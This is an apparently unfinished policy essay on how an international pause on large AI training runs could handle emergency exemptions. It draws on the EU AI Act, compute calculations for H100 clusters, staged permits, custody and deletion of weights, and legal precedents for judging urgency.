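The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If none does, the Act treats the permission as justified. After an objection, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the permission is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it, but nothing in Article 46 suspends the permission before then.

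In an urgent case, police and civil protection services can put a high-risk system into service even before they request authorisation. They must request it "during or after the use without undue delay", but there is no 24-hour limit. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs. Article 46 does not have the same rule for permission that an authority grants in advance and later withdraws.

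Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but there has been almost nothing to exempt. The July amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement did not cover the section containing Article 46, so the exception took effect at least 16 months before the rules it is an exception to. Many systems that public authorities already use need not comply until August 2030. A useful record of urgent permissions is therefore probably years away.

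### What a refusal leaves behind

Suppose a pause agreement copied these rules, and a health ministry started training a vaccine-design model before asking for permission. If reviewers refused on the tenth day, the ministry could switch off the chips within minutes, but the partly trained model would still exist.

Developers save copies of a model's weights at regular intervals during training, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A copy of 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the latest copy and enough chips could continue the run somewhere else. The copy may also be useful without further training, because models usually improve fastest early on.

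The developers would also remember which data helped, which designs failed and how to keep a large run stable. If an exempted run taught them to get the same results with a third less computation, a model that used to require 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft. Reviewers could order the developers to keep the method secret, but could hardly stop them from using it in their own later work.

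The model's outputs raise a different problem. When police delete footage after a refusal, the public usually loses little. But if the ministry's model had already produced a promising vaccine, a rule requiring the ministry to discard all outputs would destroy something people needed. A cyber-defence model might have found flaws that engineers had since repaired, and nobody would want them to undo the repairs. Yet letting applicants keep everything useful would reward them for starting without permission. Reviewers could instead pass valuable outputs to a public body or another laboratory, so that the emergency response continued and the applicant gained less from starting before approval.

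Reviewers who decide after a training run can test the model instead of relying on a forecast, but they are in a weaker position to refuse. A refusal before training avoids all of the new model's risk, while a refusal afterwards removes only as much of it as deletion can. By then the applicant has also spent the money and can point to actual benefits. Reviewers might therefore reasonably approve a run that they would have refused at the start, and an applicant who expected this would have a reason to start before getting approval.

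### Thirty days on ten thousand chips

How much an applicant can do before a refusal depends on the number of chips. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that peak. For ten thousand chips, the calculation is:

10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day

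At that rate, the cluster takes about three days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. The results for smaller and larger clusters at the same efficiency are as follows.

| H100 chips | FLOP per day | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Total after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10²² | 29 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 2.9 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

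A thirty-day limit would keep a developer with a thousand chips roughly within the ban, but one with ten thousand chips could exceed it tenfold. Scher and colleagues give training totals of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which they describe as near the frontier in 2025. Ten thousand chips could reach DeepSeek-R1's total in 12 days and gpt-oss-120B's in 15. If the Director-General under their draft used the thirty-day emergency power to lift the limit on training, and inspectors approved the run, a developer with that many chips could train either model before the power expired.

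The AI Act's deadlines would be too slow for the same reason. Police have 24 hours to request permission, and in that time ten thousand chips would perform a third of the computation needed to reach the ban. Governments have 15 days to object under Article 46, and by then the chips would have performed about five times the computation needed.

Faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic would further weaken a time limit. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit arithmetic, which developers can use for much of a training run, so thirty days could allow about twice as many operations.

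Computation therefore needs its own cap, just as the ozone treaty caps emergency use at 20 tonnes. Under a cap of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an applicant who uses ten times as many chips finishes sooner but cannot do any more training. The time limit is still useful because it prevents an applicant from saving an unused permission for a later purpose.

### A permit in stages

Reviewers could release the permitted computation in stages and test the model between stages. The example permit below covers training a vaccine-design model on ten thousand H100s, with a total cap of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ban's threshold. The whole permit expires after thirty days.

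| Stage | Cap on total computation | Running time for the stage | Checkpoint before anything further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 14 hours | Inspectors compare the computation, code and data with the application |
| 2 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 56 hours | Reviewers test the model for its stated purpose and for dangerous abilities, and compare it with existing models |
| 3 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 70 hours | Training ends, and the weights stay in custody until a full review decides on their use |

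The chips stop training at each cap and start again only if the reviewers sign, so a missed deadline or a disagreement ends the run. Article 46 has the opposite default, because a permission stands if other governments say nothing for 15 days. This default is tolerable for a system that an authority can later withdraw from use, but it works badly for training because the computation continues during those 15 days.

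The second checkpoint is at the level where the ban begins. Below that level, the MIRI draft lets officials give a run ordinary approval, without an exemption. If reviewers refuse to let the run continue past the checkpoint, the applicant keeps a model that it could have trained lawfully, and nobody has to delete anything. This avoids most of the difficulty of undoing a run, provided that the first two stages had ordinary approval.

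The training run in the example takes just under six days. If reviewers took three days at the first checkpoint and seven at the second, the applicant would have its model after about 16 days. In an epidemic whose cases double every week, daily infections would grow to about 2.7 times their earlier level during those ten days of review. The delay would do serious harm if the model's output could be used immediately, and it could set back even a vaccine that still needed months of trials by ten days.

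An applicant could reduce the idle time by starting on fewer chips. A thousand chips would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, by which time a thirty-day review would be nearly complete, and the applicant could add the other nine thousand after approval. This suits a slow-moving emergency. In a fast-moving one, FDA-style preparation beforehand might cut the checkpoints to a day or two.

Staging has weaknesses that a better timetable would not fix. A test partway through training may miss abilities that appear later. Developers often bring out a model's skills in training after pretraining, so an unfinished model can look less capable than it is. Reviewers would have to do some of that later training themselves before testing, and count it towards the cap. They should leave a margin, because they cannot know how much the next stage will add.

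The stop itself has to work quickly. Each extra hour on ten thousand chips adds 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than the MIRI draft lets anyone use without approval. If a run passed its cap at midnight and an official switched it off at eight in the morning, the applicant would have gained extra computation equal to more than half of the first stage. An automatic stop would be better. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof hardware caps that would block excess computation, and offline licensing, which could make a chip stop when its authorisation runs out. They also suggest that hardware could automatically shut down large clusters above a threshold. But they acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes.

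Until they are, the cap would depend on software and on people at the site. The applicant would probably control the software that assigns work to the chips, so inspectors would need to check its logs against independent measurements such as electricity use. They would also need authority to cut off the cluster without asking the applicant. Scher and colleagues expect monitors to begin by working out whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Being able to tell the difference would be especially useful at a checkpoint, because the applicant could run permitted models on its chips while the reviewers worked, making a long review less expensive.

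Stopping runs by default also lets a hostile reviewer end a rival's project by doing nothing. Requiring reviewers to answer by a fixed date with written reasons would expose this tactic but not prevent it. If the agreement instead let a run continue whenever reviewers missed the date, an applicant could keep a run going by overwhelming reviewers with paperwork. Under the stopping default, a wrongly stopped run can resume from its saved weights after an appeal.

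### Custody of the weights

If training goes beyond what the ban allows, someone has to keep the resulting weights from spreading. An international body could hold them in a sealed facility and encrypt every stored copy. It could divide the key between, for example, the applicant's government and the inspectors, so that neither could decrypt the weights alone.

Custody of the weights would do little good if it began only when training ended, because chips generally have to work on unencrypted weights, and the people who run the machines may be able to copy those weights at any time. The custodian would therefore have to control the facility from the start of training and run the applicant's code on its behalf. This would slow down engineers, who often need to inspect a large run to fix faults, and each visit would be an opportunity for theft.

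Limiting the speed of the facility's connection to the outside could help catch some theft. A 200-gigabyte file would take more than 18 days to send over a link that carried only a million bits a second, while a vaccine design written as text would take moments. Guards would still have to search people for drives. The link would also need monitoring, because a thief could compress the weights or send only part of them.

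A foreign custodian has no good defence against the host state, whose soldiers could seize the facility if the government decided in a crisis that it needed the model. Divided keys would protect the encrypted copies, but not weights in use on the chips. Moving the finished weights to another country would help, though the applicant might then fear that it could not use its own model when it needed to. Custody is probably most convincing when the host state would suffer badly if the pause collapsed, since it would then have a reason to leave the seals alone.

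### Restriction to one use

The permit could limit the model to the purpose that justified it. Article 5 does this for facial recognition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, except in cases of a terrorist threat. They must also limit where and for how long they use it. The cameras can scan everyone who passes, and the same equipment could search for anyone, so these limits depend on the police obeying them.

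Similarly, a model trained only on proteins and viral genomes cannot write a cyberattack, so its training data enforces part of the restriction. It might still help someone design a more dangerous virus. Instructing a general model to refuse other tasks would be weak protection if its operator could retrain it.

The restriction would be stronger if the applicant never received the model. The custodian could run it, accept only questions about the emergency and release the answers after checking them. Officials could then compare a log of every request with the permit. This would work well enough for vaccine designs, which researchers can send in batches. It would be harder for cyber-defence, where engineers may need thousands of answers an hour about confidential code they do not want a foreign inspector to read. A checker might also be unable to tell whether someone asking about a software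 flaw meant to repair it or exploit it.

Hardware changes that restrict how people deploy models may eventually help. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "model locking" among these changes. Such controls would protect a model only on machines that had them, so a thief could avoid them by running the model on older chips.

### Deletion that others can verify

When a permission ended or reviewers refused it, the custodian would have to delete the weights. Inspectors could watch the custodian overwrite or shred the drives. If a machine has to stay in service, they could fill its entire memory with random data and require it to return the same data, which leaves no room for a hidden file. Both methods can show that a particular device no longer holds the weights, but they can't rule out a copy made earlier and kept elsewhere.

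Destroying the encryption key is a stronger method because it makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies that inspectors never found. But it fails if anyone has obtained an unencrypted copy of the weights. Verified deletion therefore depends on good custody of the weights from the start, and inspectors who arrived after a run had finished could not verify much.

Deletion also has to cover what the applicant made with the model. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of its ability. A few million saved answers could therefore preserve some of that ability after the original was deleted, and they would look like ordinary text files. An agreement could require the applicant to surrender all outputs except those that reviewers had approved for release. This would be practical to enforce if the custodian had run the model and kept the log,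 but nearly impossible if the applicant's own staff had used it freely for a month.

These limits are a reason to require permission before any run that would exceed the ban, even in a real emergency. A staged permit could give that permission quickly. A run could then lawfully start before approval only where a later refusal could restore something close to the original position.

### Repairs that start first

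Fixing a dangerous fault in an existing model may be such a case. The company still has the weights from before the repair, so if reviewers refuse approval, it can delete the new version and either restore the old one or withdraw the model. A small cap, such as the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models, would leave little room to turn a repair into a major upgrade, provided that officials counted the combined compute of successive repairs toward the cap.

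Even so, the AI Act's 24-hour rule would need adjusting. Ten thousand chips would complete a repair of that size in seven hours, before the company had to tell anyone. A thousand chips would take almost three days, so a request made at the 24-hour deadline would arrive about a third of the way through. The agreement could require the company to send a brief notice the moment training starts, and forbid it to release the repaired model until reviewers had tested it. Users might wait a few more days for the correction, but reviewers could compare the original and repaired models.

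## Whether a claim of urgency can be checked

When a company gives notice that it has started repairing a faulty model, inspectors can compare the notice with the cluster's logs the same day. Checking whether the repair could have waited is harder, because a claim of urgency is partly a forecast of what will happen if nobody trains the model soon. A reviewer with a week to decide can test some parts of that forecast but must guess at the rest.

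### Four claims inside one request

A request for an urgent exemption combines four claims:

- The danger exists.
- It will strike before the ordinary decision.
- This training run would help in time.
- Nothing already permitted would do as well.

The danger is usually the easiest part of the claim to confirm, because people other than the applicant can see it. Hospitals count patients, laboratories publish a pathogen's genetic sequence, and security companies record attacks.

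The claim about timing depends on when the harm is expected and when the ordinary decision is due. The deciding body controls the date of the decision. If it can hold an extraordinary meeting in three weeks, an applicant who could not wait ten months may well be able to wait for that meeting.

To show that a training run would help in time, an applicant needs a forecast of what the model could do and a schedule for the steps that must follow, such as trials, manufacture or the installation of software updates. Reviewers can check the schedule in days by asking the people who would do the work. They can test the forecast only indirectly, for example by giving the problem to two existing models of different sizes. If the larger model does no better, reviewers have little reason to expect much from an even larger one.

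An experiment can test whether a permitted alternative would work as well, usually by trying existing models on the actual problem. The applicant has a reason to run this test badly, so someone else should run it or at least repeat it, with plenty of chips and skilled users.

All four claims have to be true. If reviewers thought each one 80% likely, and the four were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 41%, so a request can look persuasive on each claim and still probably be wrong.

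Two of the claims are in tension, because the sooner a danger strikes, the less time a training run has to help. Suppose the ordinary decision is ten months away and the run takes three months. The model would be ready in month three with an exemption and in month thirteen without one. The exemption can prevent only harm that occurs between those dates. An applicant who predicts disaster within six weeks has given a good reason for some kind of emergency action, but not for this training run.

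### What reviewers could have learned in days

The same division can be applied to the precedents.

| Case | What a reviewer could verify in days | What a reviewer could not |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide | That a pest was present, and how much gas a country had imported | Whether another treatment would have saved the crop |
| Pacific tuna observers | That borders had closed | Which vessels could have found an observer with more effort |
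| US pause on virus research | That MERS was infecting people and scientists had no mouse model | Whether an altered virus would be more dangerous to people |
| Hydroxychloroquine | That the epidemic was real, and probably that safe doses were too weak to stop the virus | Whether patients recovered faster |
| Belgian beet seed | How often the government had issued similar permits | Where virus yellows would break out |
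| Police facial recognition | Whether officers had time to telephone a judge | Whether the search would find the person |

The beet seed case is unusual because the danger itself was a forecast. In most of the other cases the danger was clear, and people argued about the alternatives. Reviewers often accepted the applicant's claims about alternatives, as EFSA did with Belgium's data. Officials under an AI pause could be stricter, because they could test an existing model, which reviewers could not do with an untried pest treatment in a Belgian field.

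### Emergencies that someone else declares

A declaration by an outside body can quickly settle whether there is a danger. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after hearing a committee of independent experts, and the country with the outbreak has no veto. A health ministry that wanted a large model trained could not issue such a declaration itself, and reviewers could confirm in a minute that one existed.

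WHO may declare an international emergency late or not at all. Its committee was divided over COVID-19 when it first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. WHO declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported its outbreak. Its committee on MERS met repeatedly from 2013 and never found that the disease qualified. A rule that required a declaration would have blocked the MERS mouse studies that NIH allowed to resume in December 2014.

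A declaration can also outlast the need for haste. The COVID-19 declaration remained in force until May 2023, when there was no longer any reason to request the design of a first vaccine because several already existed. Some governments may also not accept WHO in this role. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the organisation.

National security claims are the hardest to check, because the government that wants the exemption usually makes them. Under the American virus policy of July 2026, for example, the head of the agency that wants to fund the work can request a faster review on national security grounds. Reviewers who are not allowed to see the threat assessment can check little more than whether the right official signed the request.

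International trade law offers a partial precedent for checking claims of urgency. World Trade Organization rules let a state restrict trade to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state judges this for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, in a dispute over Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, because that was a matter of fact, but it left Russia considerable freedom to decide what its security required. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was obvious. The panel's approach would suit an AI applicant's first claim, that an emergency exists, but it would be too lenient on the others, since a real conflict does not show that a larger model would help.

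No international body plays the role for cyberattacks that WHO plays for disease outbreaks. National agencies publish warnings, but each works for a government that might be the applicant. An agreement could ask for matching warnings from agencies of two governments that are not applying. That would work for a flaw in widely used software, but poorly for an attack on one country's power grid, because rival governments might delay confirming it.

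### The International Court of Justice's test of urgency

The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, often takes years to reach a judgment. In the meantime, it can order "provisional measures" to protect the rights in dispute. The Court's *Embassy of Mexico in Quito (Mexico v. Ecuador)* (2024) gives the current test, which allows such measures only if there is a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm to those rights before the final decision.

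Finland failed an earlier version of this test in 1991. Denmark was planning a bridge with 65 metres of clearance across the Great Belt, one of the straits that connect the Baltic with the North Sea. Finnish yards built drill ships and oil rigs taller than that. Finland asked the Court to stop the work that would block their passage until it decided whether they had a right to pass.

In *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), the International Court of Justice unanimously refused Finland's request for provisional measures against a Danish bridge, mainly because of timing. Denmark admitted that the finished bridge would block the rigs Finland wanted to move through the strait, but stated that nothing would physically obstruct passage before the end of 1994, when cable work was due to begin. Finland did not contest that date, and the Court expected to finish the case before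 then. The two governments settled the dispute in 1992.

Finland had two better arguments, and both are likely to come up under a pause. The first was that the harm had already begun, because customers were avoiding shipyards that might soon be cut off. The Court replied that Finland had produced no invitation to tender for a rig that would have to leave the Baltic after 1994, and had not shown that the bridge had caused its orders to fall. An AI company that said a delay was already driving away customers or researchers should have to provide the same kind of specific evidence.

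Finland also argued that each completed part of the project would make the rest harder to change, and pointed out that offers to build the bridge would expire within weeks. The Court answered that it could still order Denmark to modify or dismantle the works, so Denmark was building at its own risk. This reasoning does not apply to training, because nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a model.

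Another difference is that Finland wanted the Court to keep things as they were, whereas an applicant under a pause wants permission to change them. If reviewers ask whether refusal would do irreparable harm, they should also ask whether approval would. For a large general model, the answer to both may be yes, and then the urgency test alone cannot decide the case.

In the 2024 case, the Court was arguably too trusting of Ecuador. Mexico sought protection for its embassy in Quito after armed Ecuadorian security forces entered it to seize a former vice-president. Ecuador promised to protect the premises and to let Mexico clear them. The Court treated the promise as legally binding, presumed Ecuador would keep it in good faith, and found no urgency. Mexico had objected that Ecuador made a similar promise in a press release hours before the raid. Under a pause, a state accused of secret training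 could also promise to stop, and reviewers would do better to rely on inspectors than on a presumption of good faith.

Critics also complain that the Court applies its test unevenly. According to *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, it discussed only some of the criteria in three recent refusals. The Court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, made a similar complaint about its refusal of Nicaragua's request against Germany, according to ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law. She agreed that Nicaragua had not met the criteria but called the Court's approach "strange" and "scanty". Reviewers of training requests could avoid this problem by giving written findings on each of the four claims, which would also show applicants what to fix before trying again.

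The Court's timetable is less useful because it is too slow. The Court took 67 days to answer Finland's request and 42 days to answer Mexico's. In 30 days, a developer with ten thousand chips could complete a training run ten times the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

### Urgency of the applicant's own making

An applicant can create urgency by waiting. A health ministry might ignore years of invitations to prepare a training plan, then ask for an exemption in the first week of an epidemic, arguing that there is no time to review a plan.

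Public authorities in the European Union must normally invite competing bids for government contracts. *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets them skip this in cases of extreme urgency, but only if the events that caused it were unforeseeable and the urgency is not "attributable to the contracting authority". A separate regulation applies almost the same rule to the EU's own institutions.

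In July 2026 the General Court (2026) showed how lenient such a rule can be. The European Commission had awarded Deutsche Telekom a contract, without competition, to keep running a secure network used by police and border authorities. BT, a competitor, objected that the supposedly unexpected events were old. The pandemic had begun in March 2020 and the war in Ukraine in February 2022, but the Commission started the urgent procedure only in November 2023, 13 months before the existing contract ran out.

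The judges held that courts must read the exception narrowly, that whoever claims urgency must prove it, and that an authority which delays unduly loses the right to the urgent procedure. They nonetheless found for the Commission on every point concerning urgency. They considered the outbreak, length and consequences of the pandemic and the war unforeseeable, as well as a series of three court orders that had kept the Commission from signing an earlier contract for a year.

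The judgment is most useful for a pause where it considers what would have happened without the delay. The Commission had cancelled the earlier tender in April 2023 and waited seven months before starting the urgent procedure. But moving to a new network would have taken at least two years, so even a competition launched in April would have finished too late. Reviewers of a training request could similarly ask whether the ordinary procedure would have produced an answer in time if the applicant had applied on the day it first knew of the danger. The applicant's emails and budget requests would show roughly when that day was.

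The judges also assessed urgency as of the date the Commission began the procedure, although it awarded the contract 13 months later. That would be a poor rule for AI training, where a danger can pass or a better model that is permitted can appear during the review.

Refusing a request because the ministry created the urgency by waiting would also punish people who catch the disease, even though they did not cause the delay. If reviewers accept the ministry's other claims, they could let a different institution carry out the training, so that patients still benefit and the ministry gains less from having waited.

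### Evidence that the applicant will not show

A government is most likely to rely on secret evidence when it suspects a rival of hidden training. It may have learned of the run from an informant or an intercepted message, and showing the evidence could expose the source. But reviewers who accept such evidence unseen can be badly misled. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The United States later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. About a month after receiving them, on 7 March, the agency told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic.

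Sometimes the applicant can protect its source and still offer something to check. It could name a building and how much power the building should be drawing, without explaining how it knows. Satellite images might show new cooling equipment within days, and an inspector who visited the building could learn much more. Finding the building empty would weaken the claim but not disprove it, because the rival could have moved the chips.

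A small panel of officials with security clearance could also read the file. Its members would be difficult to find, because they would need to understand both intelligence and AI and come from countries that the applicant trusts with its secrets and the rival trusts to be fair. It is hard to think of such a country for many disputes between the United States and China.

A sensible compromise would be to let secret evidence justify an inspection but never, on its own, a training run. If the rival refused the inspectors, the refusal would at least be public, and other states could weigh it. The rule is hard on a government whose secret evidence is true, especially under the MIRI draft, where the United States and China can each lawfully block an inspection at home. But a mistaken training run may end the pause, which is worse than the few days of embarrassment a mistaken inspection would cause.

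Reviewers can examine much of a request even when the threat is secret. For example, a defence ministry can withhold how it learned of an attack and still let reviewers see how existing models perform on a similar problem.

### Three of the four requests

The **dangerous fault** is the easiest to check. Reviewers can enter the unusual phrase and see whether the model helps with a weapon. To show that retraining would work, the company could first try a small repair, using less than the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The remaining dispute would be whether the company could withdraw the model instead. Reviewers could check this by calling the hospitals that supposedly depend on it.

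In a pandemic, reviewers can confirm the danger and its speed within days. The claim about when a new model would help is harder to check. The ministry would have to list every step from training the model to treating the first patient, then show how much sooner this would happen than if researchers used existing tools. Outsiders could also use the pathogen's published sequence to try the step at which existing models supposedly fail, and a week is enough time for a fair attempt.

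A request to train a model in response to a rival's secret training fails mainly because reviewers can't check whether the new model would help. Even if inspectors confirm the rival's run and its likely completion date, a second large model would not remove the first. It might deter the rival or help defend against the rival's model, but reviewers have no experiment that could show this in a week or even a year. They can more easily judge the responses that the pause already permits, such as sanctions or a demand for inspection.

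### Cyber defence and the PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency shows how a reviewer could check the urgency of the request for a model to defend against cyberattacks. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Each flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both advised organisations to take systems offline, so a reviewer would have had outside confirmation of the danger the same day.

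Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches were released. An applicant could truthfully have said that no treaty body would meet in time.

The request would have failed on the other two claims. The security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently some weeks later, using the same model and one of Google's. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. By October the defenders knew what was wrong and needed to install repairs on millions of servers, and a model that finished training in January would have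 been no use for that.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that finding flaws is no longer the main constraint. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a week in which the firm's engineers and existing models found hundreds of bugs in open-source software. The firm warns that models now report so many flaws that overstretched maintainers struggle to tell real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms. OpenAI writes in *Patch the Planet* (2026), about the same project, that "discovery alone does not protect users", so security engineers review the findings first to reduce the burden on maintainers. Both organisations were promoting their own programme, but maintainers' lack of time is a familiar complaint.

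This weakens a claim that defenders needed new training in the autumn of 2026, but it does not settle future cases. Nobody can count the flaws that existing models missed, and Calif itself warned that no model can yet find all bugs from simple prompts. A stronger model might also sort the false alarms or write the repairs, which would ease the shortage of people. GPT-5.6 Sol was available only because no pause had prevented its training. If a pause had begun a few years earlier, defenders would have had a weaker model, though so would most attackers.

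A future applicant could better support a claim of urgency with a test. Reviewers could collect serious flaws that engineers had recently found by other means and not yet published, then give existing models a few days to look for them. If the models missed most of the flaws, and larger models did clearly better than smaller ones, the claim would deserve serious consideration.

### How many approvals would be sound

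Even careful reviewers can approve many non-urgent requests if most of the requests they receive are not urgent. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, and assume that reviewers approve 95% of the truly urgent requests and mistakenly approve 20% of the others.

| Out of 1,000 requests | If 20% are truly urgent | If 50% are truly urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent requests approved | 190 of 200 | 475 of 500 |
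| False claims approved | 160 of 800 | 100 of 500 |
| Share of approvals that are sound | 54% | 83% |

The reviewers are equally good at judging urgency in both columns. In the first column, nearly half of the training runs they permit did not need to happen so soon, or at all.

The share of approved claims that are true could rise from 54% to 83% in two ways. Reviewers could approve only 5% of false claims instead of 20%. Or the agreement could deter three-quarters of the applicants who would make false claims, leaving 200 false claims and 200 true ones. Deterrence would also let reviewers spend longer on each file, because they would have 400 to review instead of 1,000.

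Some applicants seek urgent help on weak grounds when asking is easy. The European Court of Human Rights can order a government to hold off on an action, such as deporting someone, if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The Court's *Weekly Summary of Interim Measures* (2026) covers 69 requests examined between 21 and 25 September. The Court granted none, refused 13 and found the other 56 outside the scope of the procedure. Over the longer run, about 80% of requests are refused or found out of scope. This rate doesn't measure dishonesty, because many applicants are probably frightened and misunderstand what the Court can do. Governments and AI companies would have better lawyers, so they might make fewer hopeless requests, but their false ones might be more convincing.

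The Court's staff normally turn away requests that are incomplete, premature or plainly out of scope before a judge sees them. A pause secretariat could do the same with any request that lacked a schedule and the results of tests on existing models. The rule would add little work for an honest applicant, which would probably have tried those models already. A company trying to evade the pause would have to produce evidence against its own request or falsify it.

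Any such hurdle would also deter some applicants with real emergencies. If it discouraged 600 of the 800 false applicants in the first column and 50 of the 200 true ones, about 78% of approvals would be for real emergencies. But 50 real emergencies would never reach the reviewers, compared with the 10 that reviewers wrongly refused before. Most of the 50 would probably come from small ministries without the staff or chips to run the tests, so the secretariat could run the tests for them.

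## What keeps an emergency route from becoming permanent

Each exemption makes the next one easier to request. Later applicants learn which arguments work, and officials who have approved one training run will find it awkward to refuse a similar one. Some people conclude that a pause should have no emergency route.

### Whether to have one

The first argument against an emergency route is that a single exempted run could produce the kind of model that Scher and colleagues fear, and the harm might be irreversible. Small risks also accumulate. If each exempted run carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% after ten runs and about 40% after fifty.

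Experience also suggests that exceptions spread. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have over time become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will, according to the abstract of their chapter posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

Arms control offers precedents for having no emergency route. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, point out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements had no clause for temporarily suspending obligations. Some allowed a state to withdraw after giving notice. The first two treaties each lasted about thirty years. The United States eventually left both, but over lasting disputes that a temporary exemption would probably not have settled.

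People who favour an emergency route reply that a government facing real danger will act whether or not the rules allow it. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, argued this about terrorism and civil liberties. He respected the view that governments must protect every right at all times, but expected politicians to ignore it after a major attack and win public approval for doing so. He preferred a limited emergency regime, designed in advance, to repressive laws passed in a panic. Finke similarly warns that inflexible AI agreements invite violations. Rosendorff and Milner add that many governments would never have signed trade agreements that gave them no way to suspend their promises.

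The disagreement depends largely on what a government would do if it were refused an exemption. Suppose an exempted run carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a collapse of the pause would carry a 10% risk. If a refused government had a one-in-five chance of leaving and causing that collapse, refusal would carry a 2% risk, twice that of the exemption. If the chance were one in twenty, refusal would carry a 0.5% risk and be the safer choice. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The comparison also leaves out the chance that an exemption would lead a suspicious rival to leave.

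Rosendorff and Milner think arms control needs escape clauses less than trade does because its domestic politics are calmer, with less organised interest groups and a military that often helps to negotiate the treaty. The politics of an AI pause would probably be more like those of trade, since powerful companies would lose business and an epidemic or a cyberattack could change public opinion within days. That favours an emergency route, even though the consequences of a mistake would be more like those in arms control.

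### How a price can protect an agreement

An escape clause lets a country suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the agreement. For example, a government that has promised low steel tariffs might face a surge of imports that threatens to close the country's mills just before an election.

Rosendorff and Milner modelled two countries that repeatedly decide whether to keep such promises. Political pressure changes unpredictably, so the gain from raising a tariff is sometimes small and sometimes very large. In each round a government can keep its promise, accept a penalty to suspend it for a while, or break it and lose the other country's cooperation for good.

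Call the cost of suspension *k*. A government that pays *k* gets the same immediate gain as one that breaks the agreement, but it also keeps the benefits of future cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner use *K* for the cost at which a government would be indifferent between paying and leaving. An escape clause does its job when:

gain in normal times < *k* < gain in an emergency, with *k* no higher than *K*

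Suppose, for example, that suspending the promise is worth 2 to a government in a normal year and 20 in an emergency, and that future cooperation is worth 12.

- If suspension costs 1, the government uses the clause every year, and the agreement achieves little.
- If it costs 5, the government uses the clause only in an emergency and then returns to cooperation.
- If it costs 15, the government leaves in an emergency, because it loses only 12 by doing so.

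A country pays publicly, without being forced, to protect its reputation. The international institution only has to confirm the payment to the other members.

The history of trade rules gives the theory some support. Under the GATT, the agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation. Countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which had no such requirement, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Rosendorff and Milner attribute the difference to the burden of compensation or retaliation, but the escape clause also had the strictest standard of proof, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

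Governments therefore tend to take the easiest way out, even if it isn't the official one. When they negotiated the WTO, they tried to draw countries back to the main clause by making it easier to use. They removed the right to retaliate during the first three years and banned a popular substitute, in which an exporting country "voluntarily" agreed to sell less. The virus researchers of 2014 also had an easier way out, because a finding that the pause did not cover their project spared them the urgency test. Negotiators who attached demanding conditions to emergency exemptions from an AI pause would need to make sure that a favourable ruling on scope, or a temporary rise in the threshold, was not easier to get.

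### Why frontier training is hard to price

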